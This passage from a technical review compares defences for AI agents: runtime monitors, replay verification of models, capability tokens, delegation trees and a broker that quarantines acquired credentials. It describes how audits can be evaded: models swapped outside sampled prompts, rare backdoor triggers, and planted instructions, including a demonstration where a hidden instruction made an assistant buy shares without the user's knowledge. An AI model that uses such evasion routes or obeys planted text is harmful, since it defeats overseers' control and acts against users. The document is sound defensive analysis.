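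With a check every second, AEGIS detected all four types of attack that Li and colleagues implemented, typically in less than a second. It raised no false alarms on the normal workflows they tried. The limits in the profile alone caught only 75% of attacks, and adding patterns of known attacks raised this to 100%. The attacks that the limits missed presumably involved actions that the profile allowed, and a new attack of this kind might match no known pattern.

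If the coding agent gained a browser under AEGIS, the monitor would probably detect the change when the agent started the browser or contacted an address outside its profile. It would not detect an unused browser, or a replacement model that stayed within the profile's limits. But AEGIS can detect escalation that a manifest hash misses. If the agent found a password in a file and used it to log in to another system, the connection could violate the profile even though no tool had changed.

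Users can write the profile, choose a template or let a language model derive it from the task description, but a profile that is too broad would permit actions nobody had considered. The evidence also depends on the monitor, so Li and colleagues assume that attackers don't control the operating system or the verifier.

### Proving a computation

Verifiable computing relies on mathematics instead of trust in hardware. A program produces its answer with a proof that it did the computation correctly, and Allen and colleagues note that checking such a proof usually takes far less work than repeating the computation.

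BAID uses zero-knowledge proofs of this kind for agents. It includes a commitment to the agent's program, similar to a hash, in the agent's identity. A proof then shows that this program produced a given result. Zhou reports that for a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, creating a proof takes about 120 seconds per interaction and checking it takes about ten milliseconds. Zhou's research assistant made seven tool calls in about a minute. If each call needed a proof, creating the proofs would take about 14 minutes of computing. Zhou took the proof times from BAID's published design and did not run the system.

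A delay this long may be acceptable for a large payment, but not for routine work. BAID also has the same gap as a TEE, because adding a tool doesn't change the agent's program.

Zhou proposes a proof that takes much less computation because it covers only the comparison between an original answer and a rerun. For answers of about 1,000 characters, it takes 174 milliseconds to create. It lets an auditor confirm that the two texts match without reading either, but it doesn't prove that the declared model wrote them, so the auditor has to trust whoever did the rerun.

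### Rerunning a model behind an API

Most organisations can't measure a commercial model's software, because it runs on the provider's machines. They can run the same model on the same input again and see whether the answer is similar. Zhou calls this replay verification, and it works as follows:

1. When the agent receives a request, a ledger stores hashes of the input and the answer, together with the model version and the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. The sender signs the hash of the input, so the agent can't substitute a different request later.
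2. An auditor chooses a past request, obtains its text and checks it against the hash.
3. The auditor runs the model named in the agent's certificate on that text with the same settings.
4. The auditor compares the new answer with the original, and flags the agent if they differ by more than its certificate allows.

Zhou's main measure of similarity, CharMatch, is the number of positions at which the two answers have the same character, divided by the length of the longer answer. For example, "x = 10" and "x = 12" match at five of six positions, so they score 0.83. But if one answer begins with an extra word, every later character shifts, and the score can fall close to zero even though the answers mean the same thing.

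The method therefore needs a model that repeats itself almost exactly. Zhou tested nine models from around 2025, with randomness set to its minimum, by sending each the same prompts ten times:

| Model | Average match between its own answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
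| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

Answers from different models matched at an average of 0.114. Haiku is easy to tell apart from a substitute, but Kimi K2.5's answers resemble each other only slightly more than they resemble other models' answers. Newer models may behave differently. The size of the test is unclear. Sending 100 prompts ten times to nine models would take 9,000 calls, but Zhou reports 5,400.

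The best single threshold across all nine models was 0.146. Zhou reports a Youden's J of 0.572 at this threshold, which means that the share of honest reruns that the test flags and the share of substitutes that it accepts add up to about 43%. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence unless the model is one of the more repeatable ones.

Zhou also suggests a lower threshold of 0.10 for agents that write prose, because their wording varies more. This is below the 0.114 average for different models, although Zhou describes that average as well below the threshold. At 0.10, many substitutes would pass.

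Zhou's live test of replay verification was an easy case. An agent returned text that an attacker had written, and its match score against the rerun was 0.00, below the threshold of 0.85. A harder test used open models that Zhou had retrained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. Replay verification detected at least 90% of these in every configuration, because the retraining had also changed their ordinary answers. Zhou leaves open whether it would catch a substitute trained to imitate the original closely.

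### How much a clean audit shows

Suppose an attacker has replaced the agent's model, and let *p* be the share of real requests on which the substitute's answer would fail the comparison. The auditor reruns *n* requests, chosen independently and at random. Each passes with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them pass is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is large, a clean result is very unlikely. The auditor chooses a small probability α and rules out any value of *p* for which a clean result would be less likely than α. The values that remain satisfy (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≥ α. Taking the *n*th root of both sides gives 1 − *p* ≥ α^(1/*n*), so the largest remaining value, ε, is

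ε = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

Zhou's proof sketch has the first inequality the wrong way round but reaches the right formula.

For 50 requests and α = 0.01, the fiftieth root of 0.01 is about 0.912, so ε is about 0.088. If all 50 reruns pass, the auditor can be 99% confident that the substitute's answers would fail on no more than 8.8% of requests. Zhou's table gives 8.9%. Reducing the limit to 1% takes 459 reruns with no failures.

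An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day could still give a different answer to 88 of them without exceeding the 8.8% limit. An attacker may need to change only one answer, such as the response to a request to merge code into a company's main product. If the substitute misbehaves only when a request contains a phrase that occurs once in 10,000 requests, a random sample of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of including such a request.

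The formula also assumes that the audited requests resemble real ones. Zhou suggests a periodic audit using a standard set of 50 prompts for each of an agent's skills. But if the operator can recognise these prompts, the agent can send them to the approved model and everything else to the substitute. The agent would then pass every audit even if the true value of *p* were as high as 100%.

An auditor can avoid this by choosing past requests at random from the ledger after the agent has answered them, so the agent can't know which answers the auditor will check. However, the ledger has to be complete, and Zhou's version relies on its operator not to leave records out. The sample also covers only past requests, so it gives little evidence about a substitute that someone installs later.

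Requiring every rerun to pass would also reject some honest agents, because they sometimes fail too. If an unchanged model passes 99% of comparisons, it has about a 60% chance of passing 50 in a row. At 95%, the chance is about 8%. The auditor could allow a few failures, but the result would then be weaker. With two failures in 50, the same statistical method gives a limit of about 16% instead of 8.8%. The formula is therefore useful mainly for models that repeat themselves almost perfectly, such as Haiku in Zhou's test.

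Reruns also need the provider's cooperation. Once a provider retires a model version, nobody outside the company can rerun it to check its old answers.

### When one agent in a chain can't be checked

Agents often pass work to one another, and a rerun checks only one of them at a time. Suppose a person gives a task to a coordinator agent, which asks a researcher agent for information. The researcher sends its findings to a writer, which sends a draft to a reviewer. If the researcher's model gives very different answers each time, an auditor can't tell from a rerun whether the declared model wrote the findings.

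The auditor can still rerun the writer and confirm that its model turned those findings into that draft. But the findings may have come from a substitute, so the auditor can't trace the draft back to the person's request through approved models. The same is true of the reviewer's work, even if the reviewer's model is perfectly repeatable. Zhou proves that in a chain of any length, no output after the first agent that nobody can verify can be traced back to the start. The output may still be correct, but rerunning the agents can't show how it was produced.

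Zhou therefore recommends using the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain and putting the others at the end, where nothing depends on their output. This may mean choosing a more consistent model over one that would do the work better.

If an unverifiable model must go in the middle, Zhou recommends a checkpoint after it. A person can review its output, the agent can run in a TEE, or the system can run the step twice. The evidence they provide differs. A person who reads the researcher's findings can approve them as a new starting point for the writer, but can't tell which model wrote them.

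A missing ledger record also breaks the chain, because the auditor has no trustworthy copy of the input to rerun. Without the record of the coordinator's request to the researcher, for example, the auditor can't check the researcher's work even if the researcher's model always gives the same answer. To verify the final review, an organisation therefore needs a repeatable or attested model at each step and a signed record of every handover.

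## Can checks on each action and each delegation do the job instead?

Checks on each action and each delegation can do much of the job. If every service checks every request against the agent's current task, an extra tool matters less, because the agent can use it only for what the task already allows. Such checks can also stop an agent from using a password it found in a file, which a manifest hash can't do. But they don't detect a replaced model, and they cover only the paths that the checking software controls. A correctly approved action can also give the agent more access than intended. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an approved order for a read-only machine that returns an administrator credential. To catch that, the software must also check what the action produced.

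### Authorising every action

Under Google's BeyondCorp model, access depends on who the user is and whether their device is healthy, not on whether the request comes from inside the company's network. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design Cloudflare published in August 2026, Silverlock extends this idea to agents. Permission to start a task doesn't cover the actions within it, so software checks each one.

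Before a task starts, the software works out a ceiling on what the agent may do. It begins with an approved template for that type of task and keeps only the permissions that the agent service and the person starting the task also have. It then applies the data owner's rules. Suppose the template for bug fixes lets the coding agent read and write one repository. If the employee who starts the task may only read that repository, so may the agent. If an administrator starts the same task, the agent gets no permissions beyond the template. This limit would have helped in AppOmni's ServiceNow test, where the agents had all of an administrator's rights.

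For each action, the software fixes the complete request, including the recipient and any other argument that affects the action's reach. It then checks that request and executes exactly what it checked. This fills the gap that Mellafe Zuvic found in common frameworks, which limit the tools an agent has but not the values it passes to them.

The checks happen in the orchestration layer, which Silverlock calls the harness, and again on the network. If the coding agent gained a browser, the orchestration layer would block it because the template doesn't mention one. If the browser ran inside the agent's own process, where the orchestration layer couldn't detect it, the network check would still block its connections, provided that all outgoing traffic had to pass through that check. The network check can usually identify where a connection goes, but not always what the agent is doing there.

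Under Zhou's rule, an agent that gains a tool loses its access until someone reviews it, while Silverlock's design lets the agent carry on with its task but blocks the new tool. People approve templates instead of individual tools, so they face fewer requests, which addresses NIST's worry about approvals that nobody reads.

### A limit that only tightens

Some combinations of actions are dangerous even if each action is acceptable on its own. An agent allowed to read customer records and contact outside companies can leak the records. Silverlock addresses this with the Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions as the task touches sensitive material and never restores them during that task.

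In Silverlock's example, a finance agent reconciles accounts every night. It has permission for ten minutes to fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, open a support case with a vendor, and post one summary to a fixed channel.

1. The agent fetches the report. The policy classes it as protected, so the orchestration layer withholds it from the model.
2. The software removes the agent's access to the processor and to vendor support. The agent keeps the two ledgers and the summary.
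3. Every control point confirms the change, and the network closes any affected connections. Only then does the model receive the report.
4. The agent reads a ledger that contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case.
5. The agent tries to open the case and the orchestration layer refuses, although the original ceiling allowed it. The network refuses a direct connection too.
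6. The agent posts its summary, which has room only for a status and totals, so the account history doesn't fit.

If any control point fails to confirm in step 3, the model can't access the report. A person can't lift the restriction either. Work that needs a removed permission has to start as a new task, and if that task receives any protected data, it is under the same kind of restriction from the start.

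Silverlock reports no trials of the design illustrated by this example. Coarse policies will also block harmless work along with attacks. Silverlock suggests using the log of refusals to propose changes to future templates. A policy owner should review each proposal, since an attacker could repeat a forbidden action until it looked routine.

Data can still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over, an output format loose enough to carry extra data, or a path that the software doesn't control. A remote tool server is one such path, because it has its own outside connections. If the supplier of a hosted unit-test tool began copying the files it received, the agent's calls would look the same.

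Agents that serve several people are harder still. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, and both use the same agent. If it answers Bob from a document it read for Alice, it leaks the figures. If it uses only what both may see, it becomes less useful to Alice. Silverlock reports that no widely deployed system is known to solve this, and limits the design to tasks that run under one fixed authority.

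Silverlock also compares the model with Google's Beyond Zero, which likewise decides on each action but uses a reasoning engine to do so. A smaller ceiling would leave that engine less to evaluate.

### Tokens that can only shrink

Checks on each action need a way to carry limits from one agent to the next. With ordinary OAuth, an agent has to request a narrower token from the authorisation server. If it passes on its existing token instead, the next agent gets all of that token's permissions.

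*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. The token relies on HMAC, a hash that also takes a secret key. Someone who sees the result can't work out the key.

Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, apply macaroons to chains of agents. In their example, a user asks for the salary of a project's lead. The identity server holds a secret key *K* and creates a token for request 123. An orchestrator agent then limits the token to project data, and a manager agent limits it to reading:

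*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "rid=123")

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "domain=projects")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "op=read")

The database agent receives the three lines of text and *s*₂. If it deletes "op=read", it needs *s*₁ to make the shorter token valid, and it can't compute *s*₁ from *s*₂. It can add another restriction, because the next step needs only *s*₂ as its key. The identity server knows *K*, so it can repeat the calculation and compare the result.

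Services in this design still send tokens to the identity server for checking, so the saving is in delegation. Veski and colleagues found that delegation operations ran 30 times faster and used up to three times less bandwidth than with OAuth's standard method of exchanging tokens.

Biscuit, a newer token format, uses public-key signatures instead of a shared secret, so any service with the issuer's public key can check a token. Each holder adds a signed block of restrictions. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit tutorial* explains that a later block can't add rights because the format allows statements about basic rights only in the first block. Veski and colleagues chose macaroons because Biscuit's cryptography is slower and its tokens are larger.

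Both formats produce bearer tokens in their basic form, and neither includes a complete system for identifying agents. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, builds on Biscuit for this reason and notes that two organisations adopting Biscuit separately have no ready way to accept each other's tokens. Okta, which sells identity services, reports that no major identity provider supports either format natively.

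### From a user to an agent to a sub-agent

Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, propose tokens that shrink in the same way but also name their holder. A service can then ask for proof of possession. They illustrate this with a holiday for two in Paris:

1. The user signs a token that lets Atlas, a coordinator agent, plan the trip within a budget of $5,000 and delegate parts of the work.
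2. Atlas signs a token that lets Skyway, a flight agent, search for flights and hold seats worth up to $1,500. This token refers to Atlas's own.
3. Skyway asks an airline's service to hold two seats and presents both tokens.
4. The service checks the signatures and asks Skyway to prove that it holds the key named in its token. It then checks that Skyway's limits fall within Atlas's and that the request falls within Skyway's.
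5. Once the user approves the full plan, Atlas revokes the tokens for holding seats and issues new ones for buying them, with exact amounts.

If Skyway changed its limit to $3,000, Atlas's signature would no longer match. If Atlas gave Skyway $6,000, the signature would be valid, but the service would refuse the request because Atlas has only $5,000. In step 5, permission to spend money comes from the user, not from any agent in the chain, and in that respect it resembles a new enrolment.

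The tokens and keys stay in a wallet, a separate program that the language model can't read. Planted text might make Skyway request the wrong flight, but not reveal its key. Subramanian and Sengupta describe this design but don't test it.

Comparing each token with its parent does not limit the combined amount. Suppose Atlas gives Skyway $1,500, a hotel agent $2,500, a restaurant agent $1,000 and a transport agent $800. Each token passes because its amount is below $5,000, but together the agents can commit $5,800. Preventing this requires keeping a running total in one place, and part of the appeal of offline checking is not needing one.

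Cancelling a token has the same difficulty. A service that checks tokens entirely offline can't learn that the user has cancelled one. Subramanian and Sengupta would accept the delay of an online check in most cases. They also consider using tokens that last about five minutes, and having the service check every parent in the chain, which takes longer as the chain grows.

### What narrowing doesn't settle

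Narrowing keeps authority from growing, but the original grant can still be too broad. If the user gives Atlas access to an entire bank account, every later token can be narrower and still far too broad. Veski and colleagues therefore choose permissions before the agents start, by comparing the user's request with descriptions of the available permissions. This retrieved the right permissions perfectly for about 90% of test queries, within 17 milliseconds, from a set of more than 3,100 functions. It also removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions that agents would have if they inherited all of the user's. Narrowing couldn't repair the imperfect selections in the remaining 10% or so of cases.

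The restriction must also match what the system does. *Capability-Based Authorization for AI Agents*, a summary of a March 2026 talk by Niki Aimable Niyikiza, founder of the security company Tenuo, gives the example of a token that allows any file whose path begins with "/data/". A request for "/data/../etc/passwd" passes that test, but the two dots tell the computer to go up a folder, so it opens a system file. Niyikiza raised the share of bad requests that Tenuo's software refused from 87.5% to 100% by changing how it read such restrictions, without changing the cryptography.

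A sub-agent with few rights can also influence a parent with more. Okta describes a demonstration by the security researchers Unit 42 in which a financial assistant asked a research agent for market news. The reply contained a hidden instruction, and the assistant bought ten shares without the user's knowledge. In Okta's account, the financial assistant made the trade, so narrowing the research agent's permissions, as Okta suggests, would not have prevented it. A ratchet could have prevented it if the policy removed trading rights whenever the assistant read a message from an outside agent.

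### Zhou's trust tree

Zhou puts the limits in certificates instead of tokens. Agents can certify sub-agents but can't certify people or organisations. The certificates form a tree, and each agent's certificate must satisfy four rules relative to the certificate above it. The values here are invented for the coding agent.

| Limit | Rule for the sub-agent | Coding agent | Acceptable sub-agent | Sub-agent the verifier refuses |
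|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive credential it may use | No more sensitive than the parent's | T2 | T3 | T1 |
| Further levels of delegation | Strictly fewer than the parent's | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Models it may run | Only models on the parent's list | Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
| Requests per minute | No more than the parent's | 60 | 20 | 100 |

Each value in the last column is enough on its own for a refusal. Refusing T1 is how Zhou deals with a compromised T2 agent that tries to create a more powerful sub-agent.

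The delegation limit has to fall at each step, while the others may stay the same. It is a whole number that starts at 2, so it reaches 0 after at most two steps, and the chain can extend at most two levels below the coding agent. Without this rule, sub-agents could keep creating more sub-agents indefinitely, even if none of them gained new rights.

Zhou writes the first rule as "less than or equal to", which could mislead a developer because T0 is the most sensitive tier and T3 the least. A program that compared the digits would accept a T1 certificate from a T2 agent, because 1 is less than 2, and the rule should prevent this. The comparison has to rank tiers by sensitivity.

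A larger gap is that none of the four rules concerns tools. Suppose the coding agent certifies a sub-agent that has a web browser. All four limits can be lower than the coding agent's, and the sub-agent's tools match its own manifest hash, so every check passes. The coding agent can now get web pages through the sub-agent. A rule that a sub-agent's tools must also be on its parent's list would close the gap, but it would prevent a coordinator from delegating to a specialist that has a tool it lacks, which is a common reason to delegate. Requiring a person to approve any sub-agent with a tool its parent lacks would be less restrictive.

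*AgentCap* (2026) describes a stricter rule for tokens. A child token must name the same action and the same resource as its parent. It can't have a larger budget of calls or a later expiry date than its parent, and it must allow fewer further levels of delegation. An agent whose token covers reading one repository can therefore pass on only the right to read that repository.

Zhou also proves that a group of compromised agents can reach only what its members could reach separately, so two low-tier agents cannot pool their certificates to obtain a T1 credential. But if one agent is allowed to read customer records and another is allowed to post on a public website, the two together can publish the records without exceeding either agent's limits.

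### An approved order that returns an administrator credential

In Zhu and Wang's main example, an agent is allowed to spend 20 dollars on one isolated, read-only machine. It calls an approved tool to order one. The price is within the limit, the payment is valid, the agent is allowed to use the provider's ordering service, and the receipt matches the order. But the provider delivers an administrator credential that can also act on outside networks.

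The tool that placed the order hasn't changed, so the manifest hash still matches. A check on the action would rightly have allowed the order, because it was acceptable. The new authority exists only after the call finishes.

Zhu and Wang prove that no check on the order alone can handle this. Suppose two orders have identical records, including the receipt, but one returns a read-only machine and the other an administrator credential. A rule based only on the records must treat both orders the same way. Accepting them lets the administrator credential through, and refusing them blocks a legitimate machine. The check therefore needs information about what arrived, or a reliable guarantee from the provider that limits what could arrive.

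Cloud companies already handle part of the problem. Amazon, for example, separates permission to start a machine from permission to assign it a particular role. Zhu and Wang want one set of rules that also covers credentials, free accounts, paid services and new agents from any provider.

### Quarantine, resolution and activation

Their design places a broker between the agent and the providers. Each acquisition goes through six steps:

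1. **Propose.** The broker checks the intended order against the task's limits, which Zhu and Wang call its envelope.
2. **Reserve.** It sets aside the money or quota.
3. **Dispatch.** It saves a record of the order with a unique key, then sends the order. If it crashes and tries again, the provider can recognise the key and avoid creating a second machine.
4. **Quarantine.** Whatever the provider returns goes into a vault that the agent can't open.
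5. **Resolve.** Software asks the provider what the resource can actually do, such as which roles it has, which networks it can reach and whether anyone can copy its credential. If a detail is missing, the software must assume the most powerful possibility or leave the resource in quarantine.
6. **Activate.** The broker works out what the agent and any related agents would be able to do with the resource added. If this stays within the envelope, the agent receives a handle, a reference that works only through the broker.

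In the example, step 5 reveals the administrator credential and step 6 rejects it, so the agent never gets to use the machine the organisation has paid for.

The broker checks again each time the agent uses an active resource and issues a permit for that use only. The permit must be used up at the same instant the action takes effect. If the policy changes between the check and the action, the permit fails, which closes the time-of-check to time-of-use gap for that action.

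The envelope can also restrict combinations. For example, it can allow one agent to read sensitive data or to publish externally, but not both, and it can allow only one active sub-agent. The broker counts everything under the same issuer, controller and policy version together. If an agent registers four free accounts under four names, it spends nothing and passes any budget check, but the broker recognises one owner and refuses the second account. The Paris example lacks this kind of joint count.

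If the agent gets a refund for a credential and tries to buy another, the broker still counts the first until the provider confirms that it has been destroyed.

Every rule in an envelope must be "downward closed": if it allows a set of active resources *H*, it must also allow any *H*′ made by removing resources from *H* or narrowing them. "At most one sub-agent" meets this condition, but "every agent that reads records must have an auditor" doesn't, because removing the auditor would break it. An organisation can therefore always take something away from an agent without making the remaining set unsafe under its own policy.

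### The eight safety results and their assumptions

Zhu and Wang prove eight properties of the design:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Quarantine non-authority | Ordering, paying for, receiving or examining a resource doesn't let the agent use it |
| Backed activation | Every usable resource traces back to one current grant |
| Acquisition non-amplification | All active resources together stay within the envelope |
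| Split non-evasion | Splitting a purchase among orders, names or sub-agents doesn't get more through |
| Crash-safe at-most-once activation | One delivered resource can't become two active ones, even after crashes and retries |
| Refund non-resurrection | A refund alone doesn't make room for another resource |
| Epoch non-inheritance | Old permits and handles stop working once a grant, policy or identity they depend on changes |
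| Resource-to-effect confinement | Every use that the broker accepts falls within the resource's checked powers and the current rules |

These results depend on eleven assumptions, and four of the proofs need all of them. Some are ordinary software requirements. The database must complete each change fully or not at all, the policy code must do what its rules state, and the broker must be able to read the current version of every policy and grant. Money and quota records must be reliable, and the provider must detect repeated orders and report their final state.

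Others depend on the world outside the broker:

- Every order, delivery and use passes through the broker.
- The provider's evidence is genuine.
- The resolving software never underestimates what a resource can do.
- The broker can tell when several accounts belong to one owner.
- A use takes effect at the same moment as its permit is spent.

An ordinary web service can't check these permits, so an organisation would need to put a gateway in front of it to do so. If a provider sends a raw password to the agent, quarantine has already failed. The remaining assumption is that the rules form a finite system with definite answers, which avoids a much older problem in computer science.

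Existing protocols supply little of the evidence that the broker needs. Zhu and Wang checked 32 public specifications and other items from five sources, including MCP and A2A, for 39 pieces of information. The information was unavailable in 1,230 of the 1,248 cases, and no item supplied all 39 pieces. An organisation that adopted the design would therefore have to write software for each provider to find out what that provider had delivered.

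### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang built 60 test cases from five types of resource: paid services, allowances for calling an online service, computing environments, credentials and new agents. Each type had four harmless cases and eight unsafe ones. The unsafe cases included a stronger credential than the agent ordered, purchases split among several names, duplicate deliveries, and a policy that changed just before use.

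The system accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, 25 at activation, five at delivery and ten at the moment of use. A separately written checker gave the same result for all 60 cases and also detected all 89 attempts to tamper with the records.

For comparison, Zhu and Wang wrote six simple checks that used only details of the order, such as its price or its OAuth permissions. All six accepted all 60 cases. They designed the cases so that the order always looked valid, so this result illustrates their proof and doesn't measure how well real payment or login systems perform.

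Another test used real software containers, which are isolated packages that run a program. Parts of two coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, sent the requests, and the broker controlled Docker, a widely used container program. Each agent's software went through nine cases, which made two harmless paths and 16 unsafe ones:

| Cases | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmless path (2) | The container started and finished |
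| Unknown tool, missing context or altered request (6) | The broker refused before creating a container |
| Missing permit, changed action, outdated policy or altered container settings (8) | The broker created a container but never started it |
| Reuse of a permission to start (2) | The container started once, as allowed, and the broker refused the second start |

None of the 16 unsafe paths led to an unauthorised start request. These cases show that the broker can control a real resource, but no language model chose the actions and no outside provider took part. Zhu and Wang wrote both the attacks and the rules, as Zhou did for the capability-bound certificate. An attacker who looked for a path around the broker would be a harder test, which the proofs don't cover.

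The checks are quick. A complete case took a median of about two milliseconds on a laptop processor, not counting the network, the database or the provider.

### Why no program can check every set of rules in advance

In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that no program can determine, for every possible set of access rules, whether an agent could ever obtain, for instance, an administrator credential. With such a program, an organisation could analyse its rules once, which would be simpler than checking each action and delegation.

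They modelled access as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that resource. Commands can check whether certain rights are present and then add or remove rights, or create new rows and columns. A right "leaks" if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that didn't contain it before.

If the table can't grow, a computer can find the answer by checking every possible table. Three agents, four resources and two possible rights give 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 entries, each present or absent, so there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible tables. The search soon becomes impractical for larger systems.

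If commands can create new rows, the table can grow without limit, and Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that the commands can then imitate any computer program. Each row stands for one unit of the program's memory, and the rights in it record that unit's contents, so adding a row adds memory. The three arranged the commands so that a particular right leaks exactly when the imitated program finishes. A program that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any program would ever finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

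Agents that can open accounts, rent machines and start other agents add rows in the same way. The proof rules out a general method that works for every system, but many restricted systems can still be analysed.

Zhu and Wang avoid the problem by restricting what the broker accepts. Each type of acquisition must be registered in advance with a finite set of possible outputs, each resource must trace back to a single grant, and a program must be able to finish evaluating every rule. The broker also checks delivered resources one at a time, rather than predicting all future sequences, and refuses to activate any that would break the envelope. The drawback is that an agent can't use a new provider until someone has described what that provider can deliver.

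### Which approach catches which change

Zhu and Wang leave ordinary tool installation out of their design unless it creates something like an account or credential, so they would not review the coding agent's browser. The table assumes that the software reports the agent's tools accurately and that the checks control the relevant paths.

| Change | Manifest binding | Check on each action | Shrinking tokens or trust tree | Zhu and Wang's activation check |
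|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gains a browser | Refuses access | Refuses to let the agent use it outside the task | Refuses only at services that require a token | Doesn't apply |
| A tool's code changes but its name doesn't | Refuses access if the hash covers the code | Limits the damage on paths it controls | Misses it | Misses it |
| Someone replaces the model | Refuses access if the verifier also compares the model | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
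| An agent gives a sub-agent more authority than its own | Misses it | Refuses actions above the task's ceiling | Refuses | Refuses if the sub-agent came through the broker |
| An approved order returns an administrator credential | Misses it | Refuses uses outside the task | Misses it | Keeps the credential in quarantine |
| The agent finds a password in a file | Misses it | Refuses uses outside the task | Misses it | Doesn't apply |

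The check on each action has the fewest gaps, but it often limits what a changed agent can do without revealing the change. Suppose someone replaces the coding agent's model with one that has a hidden flaw. The new model is still allowed to write to the repository, because its task requires that, so it can put a back door in the code without any of its requests being refused. A service that relies only on such checks can confirm that each action was permitted, but not that the agent is still the one the organisation approved.
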